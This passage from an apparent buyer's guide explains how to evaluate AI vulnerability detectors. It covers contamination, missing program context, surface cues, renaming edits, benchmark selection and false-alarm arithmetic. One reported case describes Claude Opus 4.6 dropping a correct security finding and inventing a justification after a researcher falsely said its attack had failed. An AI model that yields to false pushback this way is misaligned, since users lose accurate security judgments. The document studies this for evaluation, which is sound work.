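Prior exposure seems to raise scores substantially on a related task, locating bugs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites an experiment in which models had to name the faulty file from the text of a bug report alone. They were right up to 76% of the time on projects in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real bug reports from open source software, and up to 53% of the time on other projects. Models can often work out the file from the text, as the 53% shows, but the extra 23 points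 seem to come from familiarity with the projects.

Pinzger and colleagues argue that their models weren't simply remembering the fixes, because the models flagged so many repaired functions. That is a fair point, but the models could still have remembered the flaws. A model that had learned that a function was once vulnerable might well flag both versions, as Opus 5.5 did in about half of the pairs. Flagging both counts as a success in an ordinary recall figure but not in a paired test, so the 94% of vulnerable functions that Opus 5.5 flagged is more suspect than the 42% of pairs it got right. RealVuln has a similar gap. It includes 120 safe pieces of code as traps for a model that flags everything in a familiar file, but these can't show whether the model found the real flaws by analysis or from memory.

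This evidence doesn't justify dismissing every score on old flaws as memorization. But the two most detailed null results on memorization come from models much weaker than today's agents, so a buyer should treat the share of old public flaws a detector finds as an upper estimate of the share it would find in new code.

### Keeping the answers out

The most direct remedy is to test only on flaws that became public after the model's training cutoff. But *Beyond Passing Tests* lists stated cutoffs as late as June 2026 for Anthropic's models and for Grok 4.7, which leaves only a few months of flaws to test on, and the next release will have a cutoff later than those flaws.

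Training cutoffs and CVE dates can be missing or misleading. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources that the review examined. Some developers train in stages with different data cutoffs. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data stops in September 2025, but its later training data runs to May 2026. The date of a CVE record also isn't always the date the flaw became public. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) points out that attackers may be using a flaw before its CVE appears.

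*Will It Mythos?* (2026), published on the blog "I've done some things", is an example of such a test on a hobbyist's budget. It used nine bugs that Anthropic's restricted Mythos model had found, all believed to be later than the tested models' cutoffs. Each model got the faulty file as it was before the fix, could read the rest of the project, and had one run per bug. GPT 5.5, MiMo and Gemma 4 MoE each found four of the nine, though Gemma got extra attempts because of crashes.

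Four out of nine is 44%, but with so few bugs the true rate could be from about 19% to 73%. GPT 5.5 Pro topped the leaderboard at 50% only because it had used up its $100 budget after four bugs, two of which it found. The author acknowledges these limits and writes that the test "is not proof of anything". The test is useful as a design that others could repeat with more bugs and runs.

Writing new samples avoids the shortage. AWS wrote the code in its Deception Benchmark specifically for the test, so no model could have seen it beforehand. But AWS kept only samples that frontier models found difficult, so error rates will be higher than on ordinary code. New samples can also end up in the training data of later models. The programs in Juliet were written for testing too, and they are probably in every developer's training data by now.

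Hiding a test's labels slows the leak of its answers. AWS publishes the samples but keeps the answers private, and it doesn't tell entrants which 5,127 of the 14,822 samples don't count towards the score. Entrants can still label the samples themselves or learn a little from each score they receive. Outsiders also have to trust AWS's answer key. Hiding labels doesn't help with a test based on old CVEs, because the answers are already public.

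*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* suggests two measures that take less work. A tester can randomise names and file paths for every run, which makes familiar material harder to recognise. A tester can also plant a canary, a unique string that later reveals whether a model has trained on the test but doesn't stop it from doing so.

Models can also get the answers during the test. *Will It Mythos?* deleted the version history but left the network connected, so a model could have looked up the CVEs, though there was no sign that any did. Pinzger and colleagues describe a worse case, a system called Phoenix with a reported score of 64.4% on pairs. Phoenix writes its specification of correct behaviour from material that gives away the answer: both versions of the function, the CVE description and the commit message.

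### How to run the check

1. Record the exact version of the model and the date on which its training data ends, counting later training stages as well as pretraining. If the developer gives no date, use the day that version came out.
2. Date each flaw by its first public trace, which may be a bug report or the fixing commit and not the CVE record. A flaw belongs in the "after" group only if that trace is later than the cutoff.
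3. Remove copies. Strip the spacing, compare hashes, and include any labelled data that the detector's makers trained it on.
4. Cut off the network and delete the version history. Make sure that no CVE text or commit message reaches the model.
5. Score the two groups separately, and give the number of flaws in each. *JavaVulBench* (2026) comes with a script that does this for Java, though it goes by CVE publication dates and pretraining cutoffs, which is more lenient than steps 1 and 2.
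6. Run a second model, with a cutoff earlier than both groups, as a control.

The control is needed because newer flaws may be harder to detect. Suppose the detector catches 70% of the older flaws and 50% of the newer ones, while the control catches 45% and 40%. The newer flaws then seem to be about 5 points harder, so contamination could account for about 15 points of the detector's 20-point drop.

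Small groups of flaws can hide an effect of that size. With 200 older flaws, 30 newer ones and recall near 50%, the margin of error on the gap is about 19 percentage points either way, before allowing for the control's own error. With 200 flaws in each group, it is about 10 points. A tester who can find only 30 new flaws should still report the recall on those first, with its margin of error, even if the figure for older flaws looks more precise.

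## Check whether the detector sees enough of the program

A test with correct labels and new code can still be unfair if the detector cannot see the part of the program that determines whether the code is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues give the example of CVE-2021-29599, a flaw in TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running machine-learning models on phones and other small devices. The faulty function, shown below in simplified form, helps split an array into equal pieces.

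```cpp
int ResizeOutputTensors(int length, int num_splits) {
    if (length % num_splits != 0)
        return UNEVEN;                  /* refuse to cut unequal pieces */
    int piece = length / num_splits;
    /* ... give every output this length ... */
    return OK;
}
```

The line with `%` checks that the pieces are equal in size. But `%` computes the remainder of a division, so if `num_splits` is zero, the check divides by zero and the program crashes. The code would be safe if all its callers rejected zero. In the real program, though, the value comes from the model file, and according to NIST's *CVE-2021-29599 Detail*, an attacker can craft a model that sets it to zero.

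### How often the function is not enough

In most research, detectors have had to decide without this information. Of the 81 papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed, 88% define the task as judging a function in isolation, as do 95% of those from 2024. Only 10 used files, commits or whole programs.

Risse's team then tested whether a function's code alone is enough to identify its flaw. Two researchers examined the 151 functions that the team's label audit had confirmed as vulnerable, and concluded that the code alone was never enough. They disagreed at first on about 2% of the functions, but there was no function that both considered self-contained.

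| What the flaw depended on | Functions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another function that this one calls | 73 (48%) | A Wi-Fi driver overflows a buffer only if a helper function returns certain data |
| An argument that a caller passes in | 64 (42%) | `num_splits` |
| A global variable or macro | 9 (6%) | An image library's buffer is too small only under certain build settings |
| A type declared elsewhere | 3 (2%) | A multiplication overflows only if a menu item takes up enough memory |
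| The system the program runs on | 2 (1%) | A particular file has to exist in a directory |

The top two rows cover 137 of the 151 functions, but they require different context. A detector needs the code of a function's callers to resolve an argument and the code of the called function to resolve a call. A tool that adds only called functions to its input still can't tell whether `num_splits` can be zero.

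The team also sampled 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. One of these, from the web cache Varnish, crashes if its caller passes it a null pointer.

The 82 are weaker evidence, because almost any C function that takes a pointer will crash on a bad one. The researchers did not check whether any caller actually passes one, so the 82 cannot be counted as missed flaws. The result for the 151 is stronger, but all three datasets consist mostly of C, where functions routinely rely on their callers to pass valid pointers and sizes. Other languages may differ. Finding no exceptions among 151 functions is also consistent with up to about 2% of such functions being self-contained.

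Unless some caller can pass zero to `ResizeOutputTensors`, its missing check for zero is only a weakness rather than a vulnerability. A reviewer could still reasonably recommend adding the check regardless of who calls the function.

### Why a better model is not enough

Suppose 100 programs contain an identical copy of the function, and in 30 of them some caller can pass zero. A detector that reads only the function receives the same input 100 times. If it labels every copy "vulnerable", it catches all 30 flaws but raises 70 false alarms, and if it labels every copy "safe", it misses all 30. Its accuracy can't exceed 70%, however capable the model is. Guessing doesn't help either, because flagging half of the copies at random will, on average, flag half of the safe ones and half of the vulnerable ones.

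If the same input can have two correct answers, the question is ill-posed. A better model can guess better, for instance from how functions with similar names are usually called, but the input still lacks the fact needed to settle the answer.

Strict labelling does not ensure that a detector sees enough of the program. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from PrimeVul, the dataset with the strict labelling rules. PrimeVul correctly labels as vulnerable a function from the MariaDB database whose entire body was `return true;`. MariaDB's query optimiser relied on that return value when it rearranged queries, and for some queries the value was wrong and the database crashed. Nobody could work that out from the function's code alone.

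*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes two ways a test without context misleads. A model may flag a repaired function because the test omits the context that makes it safe, or it may give the right label while pointing at irrelevant lines. Missing context may therefore explain some of the poor results on PrimeVul's pairs. Surface cues are the most likely explanation for high scores on isolated functions.

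### Ways out, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to let the detector return "can't tell". A detector that used this option correctly would return it for all 151 vulnerable functions that Risse's team examined and at least 82 of the 90 safe ones, so it would classify at most 8 of the 241.

A detector can instead report the condition under which the code is vulnerable, such as "this crashes if `num_splits` is 0". That statement is true whatever the callers do, and a reviewer knows exactly what to look up. Developers of static analysis tools have long used such preconditions. However, someone has to check the conditions, and there will be many, since most safe functions have one too. A gate can't act on a condition until someone has checked it. Risse and colleagues suggest that the tool could also generate a small program in which the function fails, which someone could then compare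 with the real callers.

A program slice contains only the statements that affect one chosen operation, whichever functions they are in. For the TensorFlow Lite flaw, the slice would run from the code that reads the model file to the division. A good slice is short and contains what the detector needs. But somebody has to choose the operation first, and choosing the right division out of thousands is a large part of finding the flaw.

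Agents that can search the whole repository avoid that choice, but they take more money and time. In the project-scale study by Li and colleagues that also tested Codex and Claude Code, specialised AI tools cost up to $1,248 for a single project, and the longest run took more than three days. Those maximums come from older models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4. A tool with access to the whole repository may still not follow the code far enough. The study attributed 861 of its 5,896 false warnings to tracing that stopped too early, though that count includes warnings from traditional tools.

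### What happens when the same model gets more context

Whether adding missing context improves a detector's results depends on how the context is chosen. Experiments show this by keeping the model fixed and varying what it reads.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive models on vulnerable functions in C, C++ and Python. The models received these functions alone, with the functions they call, or with their callers. No model improved significantly with the extra code. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. GPT-4.1 Mini got much worse, flagging 74% of 237 functions when given them alone and 54% when also given the functions they call. On 213 functions, the share GPT-5 Mini flagged fell from 88% to 77% when callers were added. The extra code roughly doubled the length of the C prompts.

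This is weaker evidence against context than it looks. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Seeing the callers should mainly reduce false alarms on safe code, which the test didn't include.

Another of its results seems to contradict Risse's team. A reviewer graded 251 of Haiku's explanations, all written from the function alone, and gave 97% of them full marks for the type, place and cause of the flaw. These flaws are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. The two findings can both be true if a function often shows where the dangerous code is but not whether an attacker can reach it. For example, Haiku could describe the division by zero perfectly without any information about what the callers do.

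*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* used equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, so guessing would score 50%. UniXcoder, a small code model, scored 56.7% on PrimeVul functions alone and 54.2% with the surrounding code added. Its input was limited to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for context. Replacing the raw surrounding code with summaries of the most relevant parts gave 55.3%, still below the score for functions alone. The study's own system, CPRVul, uses a larger model trained to write out its reasoning, and it scored 67.8%. Without the step that selects context, it scored 65.4%, about two points lower. Without the reasoning training, it scored 52.5%, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning.

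More recent experiments use agents. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) scanned a production codebase whose flaws were not public at the time, which limits the risk of contamination. They tried a minimal prompt, a detailed security prompt, and the detailed prompt with a call graph (a map of which functions call which). The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run.

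| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

The middle column shows that adding the call graph helped only Gemma. The other three models did better with the detailed prompt alone, as Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge. This complicates their main comparison, between the first and last columns, which suggests that context helps weaker models and makes no difference to GPT-5.5. With two runs per cell, and results that can shift by a third between runs, the smaller differences may be noise. The agents could also open other files themselves, so the experiment measured the value of being given a call graph, not of having access to the code.

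In another version of the experiment, the agent could query the call graph through a tool. GPT-5.5 used it in every batch of files, but Gemma used it in only 3 of 32 batches and therefore rarely saw the extra context.

The clearest gain comes from *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 35 C and C++ repositories, each with a known flaw in access control or in what the program reveals. Their system, Antaeus, ranks the functions in a repository by relevance to security. It then shows the model each high-ranking function together with the code of the functions it calls, the definitions it uses, and a project summary covering what the software is for, who uses it, and what it has to protect. The model lists each sensitive operation and the conditions that make it safe, then assesses whether the code meets them.

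| How Claude Opus 4.7 read the code | Flaws found (of 35) | Other findings | Cost per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function at a time | 9 | 2,009 | about $1 |
| As an agent, free to explore | 5 | 410 | about $8 |
| As an agent, with the ranked list | 13 | 1,060 | – |
| Antaeus without the nearby code | 13 | – | – |
| Antaeus without the project summary | 11 | – | – |
| Antaeus | 20 | 1,732 | about $15 |

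The agent that was free to read the whole program found fewer flaws than the same model reading isolated functions. Armillotta and colleagues attribute this to the agent choosing which functions to examine and skipping most of them. Removing either of the two kinds of context caused Antaeus to find at least seven fewer flaws.

The comparison somewhat favours Antaeus, because its designers built it for these two types of flaw and a flaw counts as found if any of three runs found it. Antaeus also missed 15 of the 35 known flaws and produced about 87 other findings for each one it caught, though some of those may be real flaws that nobody has reported. The comparison is still good evidence that well-chosen context can double the number of flaws a strong model finds, and that simply giving an agent the repository may not.

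### Context that is not in the code

One of the 35 flaws was in libvirt, software for managing virtual machines. Libvirt lets some clients connect with read-only rights, and its functions that change settings are supposed to reject those clients. A function that sets a timeout lacked the check, so a read-only client could set the timeout to zero and disrupt the service. Each line of the function is correct, so the mistake is visible only when the function is compared with how the rest of the project handles access rights. Antaeus found the flaw only when it had the project summary. Even with the summary, judging the flaw's severity requires knowing who has read-only access, which each installation's administrator decides.

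Other protections lie outside the repository. Galea Curmi and Wilde note that a flaw they confirmed in the code may be harmless in practice because of a login system in front of the service, a network policy, a limit on requests or a hardened server. The maintainers may also know about the risk and accept it. In their detailed prompt, Galea Curmi and Wilde tell the model not to count protections in proxies and firewalls, because these are too easy to misconfigure or bypass. That policy is reasonable, but the tool's maker has chosen it for the owner, and an owner with a well-run firewall will reject some of the resulting findings. The opposite policy has a worse failure, because if a detector passes code that a firewall protects, the pass stops being valid when someone moves the service out from behind it.

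Sometimes the missing context is a rule that nobody wrote down. Chaddha and Cao, in *AI code review has come a long way*, describe a banking app in which a customer could dispute a small payment and receive a far larger refund. No line of code looks dangerous, and a reviewer has to know that refunds shouldn't exceed payments. Neo found this flaw by testing the running app as well as reading its code. Chaddha and Cao's company sells Neo, so their comparison with rival products deserves caution. They also describe a false alarm. Claude Code flagged a profile page that seemed to accept any field a user sent, including one that would make the user an administrator, but a list of permitted fields elsewhere in the app blocked the attack.

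### Questions to ask about what a tool reads

1. **What exactly did the model receive for this verdict?** "Repository-aware" can mean anything from a full search to a one-paragraph summary. Ask to see the complete input for one finding and for one piece of code that the tool passed.
2. **Does it read callers as well as called functions, and how many levels of each?** Antaeus includes called functions one level down, so a check two levels away may escape it.
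3. **What happens when the context doesn't fit?** A tool that silently cuts off the excess may drop the one check that matters. It should report that it did so.
4. **Which files did the agent open?** A log shows whether it used its access, and which functions it never examined.
5. **Can a verdict change when the function doesn't?** A new caller that passes zero makes an old, unchanged function vulnerable. A gate that reads only the edited lines will let that through unless it also looks at the functions they call.
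6. **What does the tool assume about the deployment?** Someone who knows the network and the access rights should write the assumptions down, and rerun the review when they change.
7. **Does the context affect the answer?** Take a function such as `ResizeOutputTensors` and prepare two copies of the program, one whose callers reject zero and one whose callers don't. The detector should flag only the second. Repeat this with a few dozen functions and several runs each. A detector that gives both copies the same verdict is not using the callers, even if it has read them.

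## Check whether it reads the code or reacts to surface cues

Many detectors have scored well on isolated functions that don't contain enough information to show whether they are vulnerable. A detector can do this by relying on surface cues, which are features that correlate with the label in the test data but don't make code vulnerable. For example, if most of the vulnerable functions in a test came from one project, variable names common in that project would be a cue.

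Risse and colleagues measured how far cues can go by hiding the code itself. They counted how often each word occurs in a function, threw away the order of the words, and trained a simple classifier on the counts. Such a classifier can't distinguish `if (claimed > received) return;` from `if (received > claimed) return;`, although only the first would fix Heartbleed. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The F1 scores were:

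| Dataset | Word counts only | Best published detector | Flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The last column follows from the share of functions labelled vulnerable, which Risse's team put at 4.5% for BigVul, 47.9% for Devign and 5.4% for DiverseVul.

On BigVul, a detector that uses only word counts achieves most of the best published score. Leaked copies can't explain much of this, since only about an eighth of BigVul's vulnerable test functions have an exact copy in the training set. On Devign, flagging every function would score slightly higher than using word counts, so accuracy is a better guide. Word counts reached 63% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best published detector and 52% for marking every function safe. On DiverseVul, word counts did hardly better than flagging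 every function, so the best detector must have used more than word counts.

The experiment shows that a tool can score 0.86 on BigVul with no information about how the code works, so a score that high is not evidence that a detector finds flaws. The experiment doesn't prove that the published detectors rely on surface cues, because two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways. Risse and colleagues acknowledge this, though elsewhere in the paper they call cues the only plausible explanation. A buyer who sees a high score on a large labelled dataset should ask what a classifier using only word counts would score on it, because only the difference between the two scores could be evidence that the detector reads the code.

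### Edits that should and shouldn't change the verdict

A more direct check is to edit the code and see whether the verdict changes when it should. In the vulnerable version of `answer`, the simplified Heartbleed function, renaming `claimed` to `n` throughout is a meaning-preserving edit. The program behaves as before, flaw included, so a detector that flagged the original should flag the renamed version too. Adding the missing length check removes the flaw, so the detector should stop flagging the function. Paired tests such as PrimeVul's check how a detector handles this second kind of edit.

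Neither check is enough alone. A detector that flags everything looks stable when someone renames a variable, but it fails a paired test because it flags both versions. Another detector could get a pair right by relying on a superficial difference between the versions, which meaning-preserving edits help to catch.

The vulnerable and patched versions of a function are hard to tell apart because a patch often leaves the dangerous statement unchanged. Heartbleed's `memcpy`, for example, is the same before and after the patch. Pinzger and colleagues marked the exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, and in 113 of them the patch changed none of those statements. A detector that reacts only to the dangerous statement will flag both versions of such a function. Claude Opus 5.5 usually failed on these pairs by flagging both, while Qwen 3.8, a much smaller open model, more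 often failed by flagging neither.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, ran both kinds of check on six trained classifiers that were among the best of their time. For the paired test, they added the repaired version of each vulnerable function in Devign. The classifiers' average accuracy was 65.7% on the ordinary Devign test and 43.4% on the pairs. Random guessing would get 50% on the pairs, and so would flagging both versions every time, so a lower score means that the classifiers flagged only the repaired version more often than only the vulnerable one.

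Wrong labels explain some of this, but not most of it. If neither version of a function is vulnerable, a perfect detector calls both safe, and the test counts one of those verdicts as wrong. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the "vulnerable" labels and found 68 correct, which would limit a perfect detector to about 84%. Risse's later audit found 47% correct, which would lower the limit to about 74%, still far above 43.4%.

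They also applied 11 meaning-preserving edits, such as adding comments or reordering a function's parameters, which lowered accuracy on Devign by 2.5 points on average. Renaming lowered accuracy by about one point at most, while pasting other code into a comment lowered it by 2 to 12 points, depending on the classifier. Retraining on edited code recovered about 69% of the loss when the training and test edits were the same. When they were different, the loss was about 30% larger than without retraining. So if a vendor says its detector handles renaming because it trained on renamed code, the buyer still doesn't know how it handles other edits.

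### The same check on current agents

Those classifiers are outdated, but current agents have a similar weakness. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested six combinations of model and harness, with models including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each agent received a codebase with a known flaw and had to produce an input that crashed the vulnerable version but not the patched one. This is a stricter test than flagging a function, because an agent can't pass just by recognising that a function looks suspicious.

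The team collected 21 kinds of routine edit from real development histories and applied them to the codebases. After each edit, they ran the project's own tests and replayed the known crash, which confirmed that the flaw had survived. The average success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% on the edited code. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, had the highest success rate on the original code, at 63.3%, but fell to 36.8% on the edited code. Even with four times the budget, it still had a gap of about 20 percentage points on the edits that hurt it most.

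Human developers can cause the same effect when they tidy code. In Mongoose, a networking library, two successive versions do the same thing and contain the same flaw. The agent found the flaw in the first version but followed a false lead in the second.

Zhu and colleagues also tried six artificial edits on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a success rate of 63.3% before the edits. Reformatting the code made no real difference (66.7%), but renaming alone cut the rate to 23.3%, a much bigger effect than Risse and Böhme found. This is probably because an agent uses names to search a repository and work out what each part is for, which the older classifiers never had to do. The new names were also confusing and would slow down a human reviewer too.

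The percentages are consistent with only about 20 tasks, each run three times, so differences of a few points mean little, but a fall of 40 points is too large to dismiss. It shows that recall measured on tidy, well-named code may not apply to a codebase with poor names. It doesn't show that the agent ignores what the code does, since the agent still built working crash inputs for some of the renamed programs. Zhu's team made its 21 kinds of edit without regard to where the flaw was, and code written to mislead a reviewer is a harder case.

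### Safe code that looks dangerous

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tested the opposite error with its Deception Benchmark, released in September 2026. Much of the benchmark's safe code contains a familiar dangerous pattern along with something that makes it harmless. One AWS example is a web page that looks up a user's text in a database. This resembles SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as a database command. But the program sends the text separately from the command, so the database never executes it.

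The benchmark's 14,822 samples are in 16 programming languages and cover more than 70 CWE categories. The 9,695 scored samples, roughly half of them vulnerable, come in two types:

- **Code-level samples (6,988)** come in vulnerable and safe versions that differ by a subtle fix, much like the pairs in PrimeVul.
- **Environment-gated samples (2,707)** show the same code in different deployments. The code may let an attacker make the server send requests to internal systems, for example, while a network rule in one of the deployments blocks those requests. The model sees the rule and has to take it into account.

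AWS generated the samples with AI and tried them on leading models. It made samples harder when models classified them correctly, and excluded those that models could classify easily (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*).

AWS tested 12 models from five providers. Each model got one attempt per sample, with no tools. AWS used two prompts, one asking directly for a verdict and the other asking for proof that an attack would work.

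| Model | Safe code flagged, asked directly | Flaws missed, asked directly | Safe code flagged, asked for proof | Flaws missed, asked for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.9% | 32.0% | 16.8% |
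| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 1.2% | 45.2% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

When asked directly, the models missed almost no flaws, but only because they flagged most of the code. Mistral Large caught every flaw but also flagged 99% of the safe code, so its verdicts carried almost no information. For every model, asking for proof reduced false alarms but increased missed flaws. AWS's minimum for production use is keeping both error rates below 10%, and no model met it with either prompt. AWS adds that the models did worse on the environment-gated samples, where they flagged the code and ignored the network rule beside it.

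Claude Opus 5 had by far the fewest false alarms when asked directly. On 1,000 samples, half of them vulnerable, its rates would give:

| Prompt | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | Safe samples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 474 | 26 | 208 | 70% |
| Asked for proof | 416 | 84 | 125 | 77% |

Asking for proof would spare reviewers 83 false alarms but let 58 more flaws through. The change in accuracy, from 77.3% to 79.3% in AWS's results, barely reflects this trade-off. It might be acceptable if the detector only gives advice, but probably isn't if the detector is a gate that code must pass.

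### How far to trust the benchmark

Because of this selection, the error rates don't apply to ordinary code. The selection probably affected false alarms most. When asked directly, the models got about 95% or more of the vulnerable samples right, so most of those can't have been hard for them. A vulnerable sample was presumably kept because models failed on its safe counterpart.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports much lower false-alarm rates on another test. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 36% of safe samples and GPT-5.4 flagged 33%, compared with 85.5% and 81.0% in AWS's direct test. The paper's test had only 72 safe samples, and the paper uses it to promote its own specialised model, but the gap is far too big to be chance. Different prompts may explain part of it.

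Sample selection also makes the benchmark a poor way to rank models. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older open model, had higher accuracy than GPT-5.6 Sol with both prompts. A likelier explanation than greater skill is that AWS adjusted the samples until the newest models got them wrong, and Llama got some of them right because it makes different errors.

Some of the false alarms also reflect differences of policy. Galea Curmi and Wilde's detailed prompt required the model to ignore network protections. A model that did so would flag many of the environment-gated samples that AWS labels safe, and many security teams would want it to. These samples make up 28% of the scored set.

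AWS also has a commercial interest, because it sells security tools and weak results for general-purpose models help sellers of more specialised products. But Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite was among the 12 models and did badly, and anyone can download the samples and look for unfair ones.

The most important objection for a buyer is that nobody sells a detector that works like this. Real products use a harness, software that lets the model open files, run tools and check its own findings. AWS admits that it didn't measure such systems, but gives two reasons to doubt that a harness solves the problem. First, repeated checking has been shown to work mainly for attacks, where an exploit either works or doesn't, and no comparable signal confirms that code is safe. Second, AWS argues that extra passes only repeat the same judgement, because a harness "still inherits the base model's understanding".

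The first reason is sound, but the second goes too far, and AWS's own results count against it. Changing only the prompt cut GPT-5.4's false alarm rate from 81% to 10% and raised its accuracy from 60% to 78%, so a single direct answer didn't capture everything the model could work out about the code.

Having a second agent check the first one's findings also helps. In Pinzger and colleagues' two-agent system, the first Opus 5.5 agent flagged 957 suspicious statements in the 200 repaired functions, and the second confirmed only 281. In the vulnerable functions, the first agent found 250 of the statements that the researchers had marked as exploitable, and the second confirmed 230 with a correct explanation. The check therefore removed about 71% of the flags on repaired code and only 8% of the correct findings. But Opus 5.5 still confirmed at least one flag in 54% of the repaired functions,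 which supports AWS's broader point that a harness doesn't eliminate the problem.

A checking step has to overcome errors like one described in Checkmarx's *Unearned Confidence*. A researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether the fix for a file-upload flaw in OpenEMR, a medical records system, was sufficient. The model said it wasn't. It had treated a function that enforces a list of permitted file types as a minor check and called a protection optional, although OpenEMR turns it on by default. When the researcher pointed out both facts, the model corrected itself.

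The model's willingness to correct itself is weak evidence that it understood the code and only needed a better prompt, because it also gave up a right answer when challenged. The researcher asked about the fix for a second flaw, and the model correctly said that an attacker could get around it. When the researcher falsely told it that its attack had failed, the model came up with a convincing explanation of why the attack couldn't work. Checkmarx sells security tools and describes only two cases, but anyone can repeat the experiment. A checking agent should look for evidence in the code, not just be told that the first answer was wrong.

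### A small test to build

An organisation can run all of these checks on its own code. It needs about 40 flaws that its developers have already fixed, preferably in private code or after the model's training cutoff. For each flaw, it also needs a known attack that works before the fix and fails after it.

For each flaw, the evaluator prepares four versions of the program: the vulnerable one, the repaired one, and an edited copy of each. The edited copies have a different layout and consistently renamed variables and functions, with plain names that neither help nor mislead the detector. The evaluator then reruns the project's tests and the known attack to confirm that the edits changed neither the program's behaviour nor the flaw. The evaluator also removes comments, commit messages and file names that mention the fix.

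The detector gets one version at a time, in a fresh session, with the same tools and access it would have in real use. It runs three times on each version because results can vary between runs. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested six models on flaws in WordPress plugins, and none gave the same result every time across three rounds. Forty flaws in four versions each come to 480 runs.

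A version should count as flagged only if the detector describes the known flaw, and any other problem it reports should be set aside for someone to check. A detector can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Pinzger and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 got 59 of 200 pairs right but identified the flaw in only 42 of them. *Beyond True or False* (2026) also found that correct verdicts often came with flawed reasoning.

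Then take the majority verdict for each version and look at the pattern for each flaw:

| Vulnerable | Vulnerable, edited | Repaired | Repaired, edited | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass | The verdict follows the flaw |
| Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | The detector reacts to something in all four versions, such as a call to `memcpy` |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The detector doesn't recognise the flaw |
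| Flag | Pass | Flag | Pass | The detector reacts to names or layout |

The main result is the share of flaws that show the pattern in the first row. Tossing a coin for each version would produce that pattern for about 1 flaw in 16, and flagging everything would never produce it. With 40 flaws, the margin of error is up to 15 points either way. That sample is large enough to tell a detector that reads the code from one that guesses, but too small to choose between two good ones. Running the detector more times on the same flaws makes each verdict steadier but doesn't remove the need to test more flaws.

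A useful test also includes safe code that looks dangerous. One good source is code with old static analyser warnings that an engineer investigated and dismissed for a reason that still holds. Its selection didn't depend on AI models getting it wrong, so the share of it that the detector flags will be more relevant to the organisation than any figure from the Deception Benchmark.

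## Measure false alarms at realistic rates

The share of a detector's findings that are wrong depends on how common vulnerable code is, as well as on the detector. A test can therefore mislead if vulnerable code is much more common in it than in daily use. About half of the scored samples in AWS's Deception Benchmark are vulnerable, but a team that reviews every change to a mature product may see hundreds or thousands of safe changes for each vulnerable one.

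Let *p* be the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The detector correctly flags a share *p* × *r* of all changes and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*) × *f*, so

precision = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a detector reviews 10,000 changes, of which 1% are vulnerable. It misses 10% of the vulnerable changes and flags 10% of the safe ones. It then catches 90 of the 100 vulnerable changes and raises 990 false alarms on the other 9,900, so only about 8% of its 1,080 findings are correct. If 0.1% of the changes are vulnerable, it catches 9 of the 10 vulnerable changes and raises 999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its findings are correct.

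The table gives the precision of a detector with 90% recall.

| False positive rate | Half of the code vulnerable | 1% vulnerable | 0.1% vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 99% | 48% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 47% |

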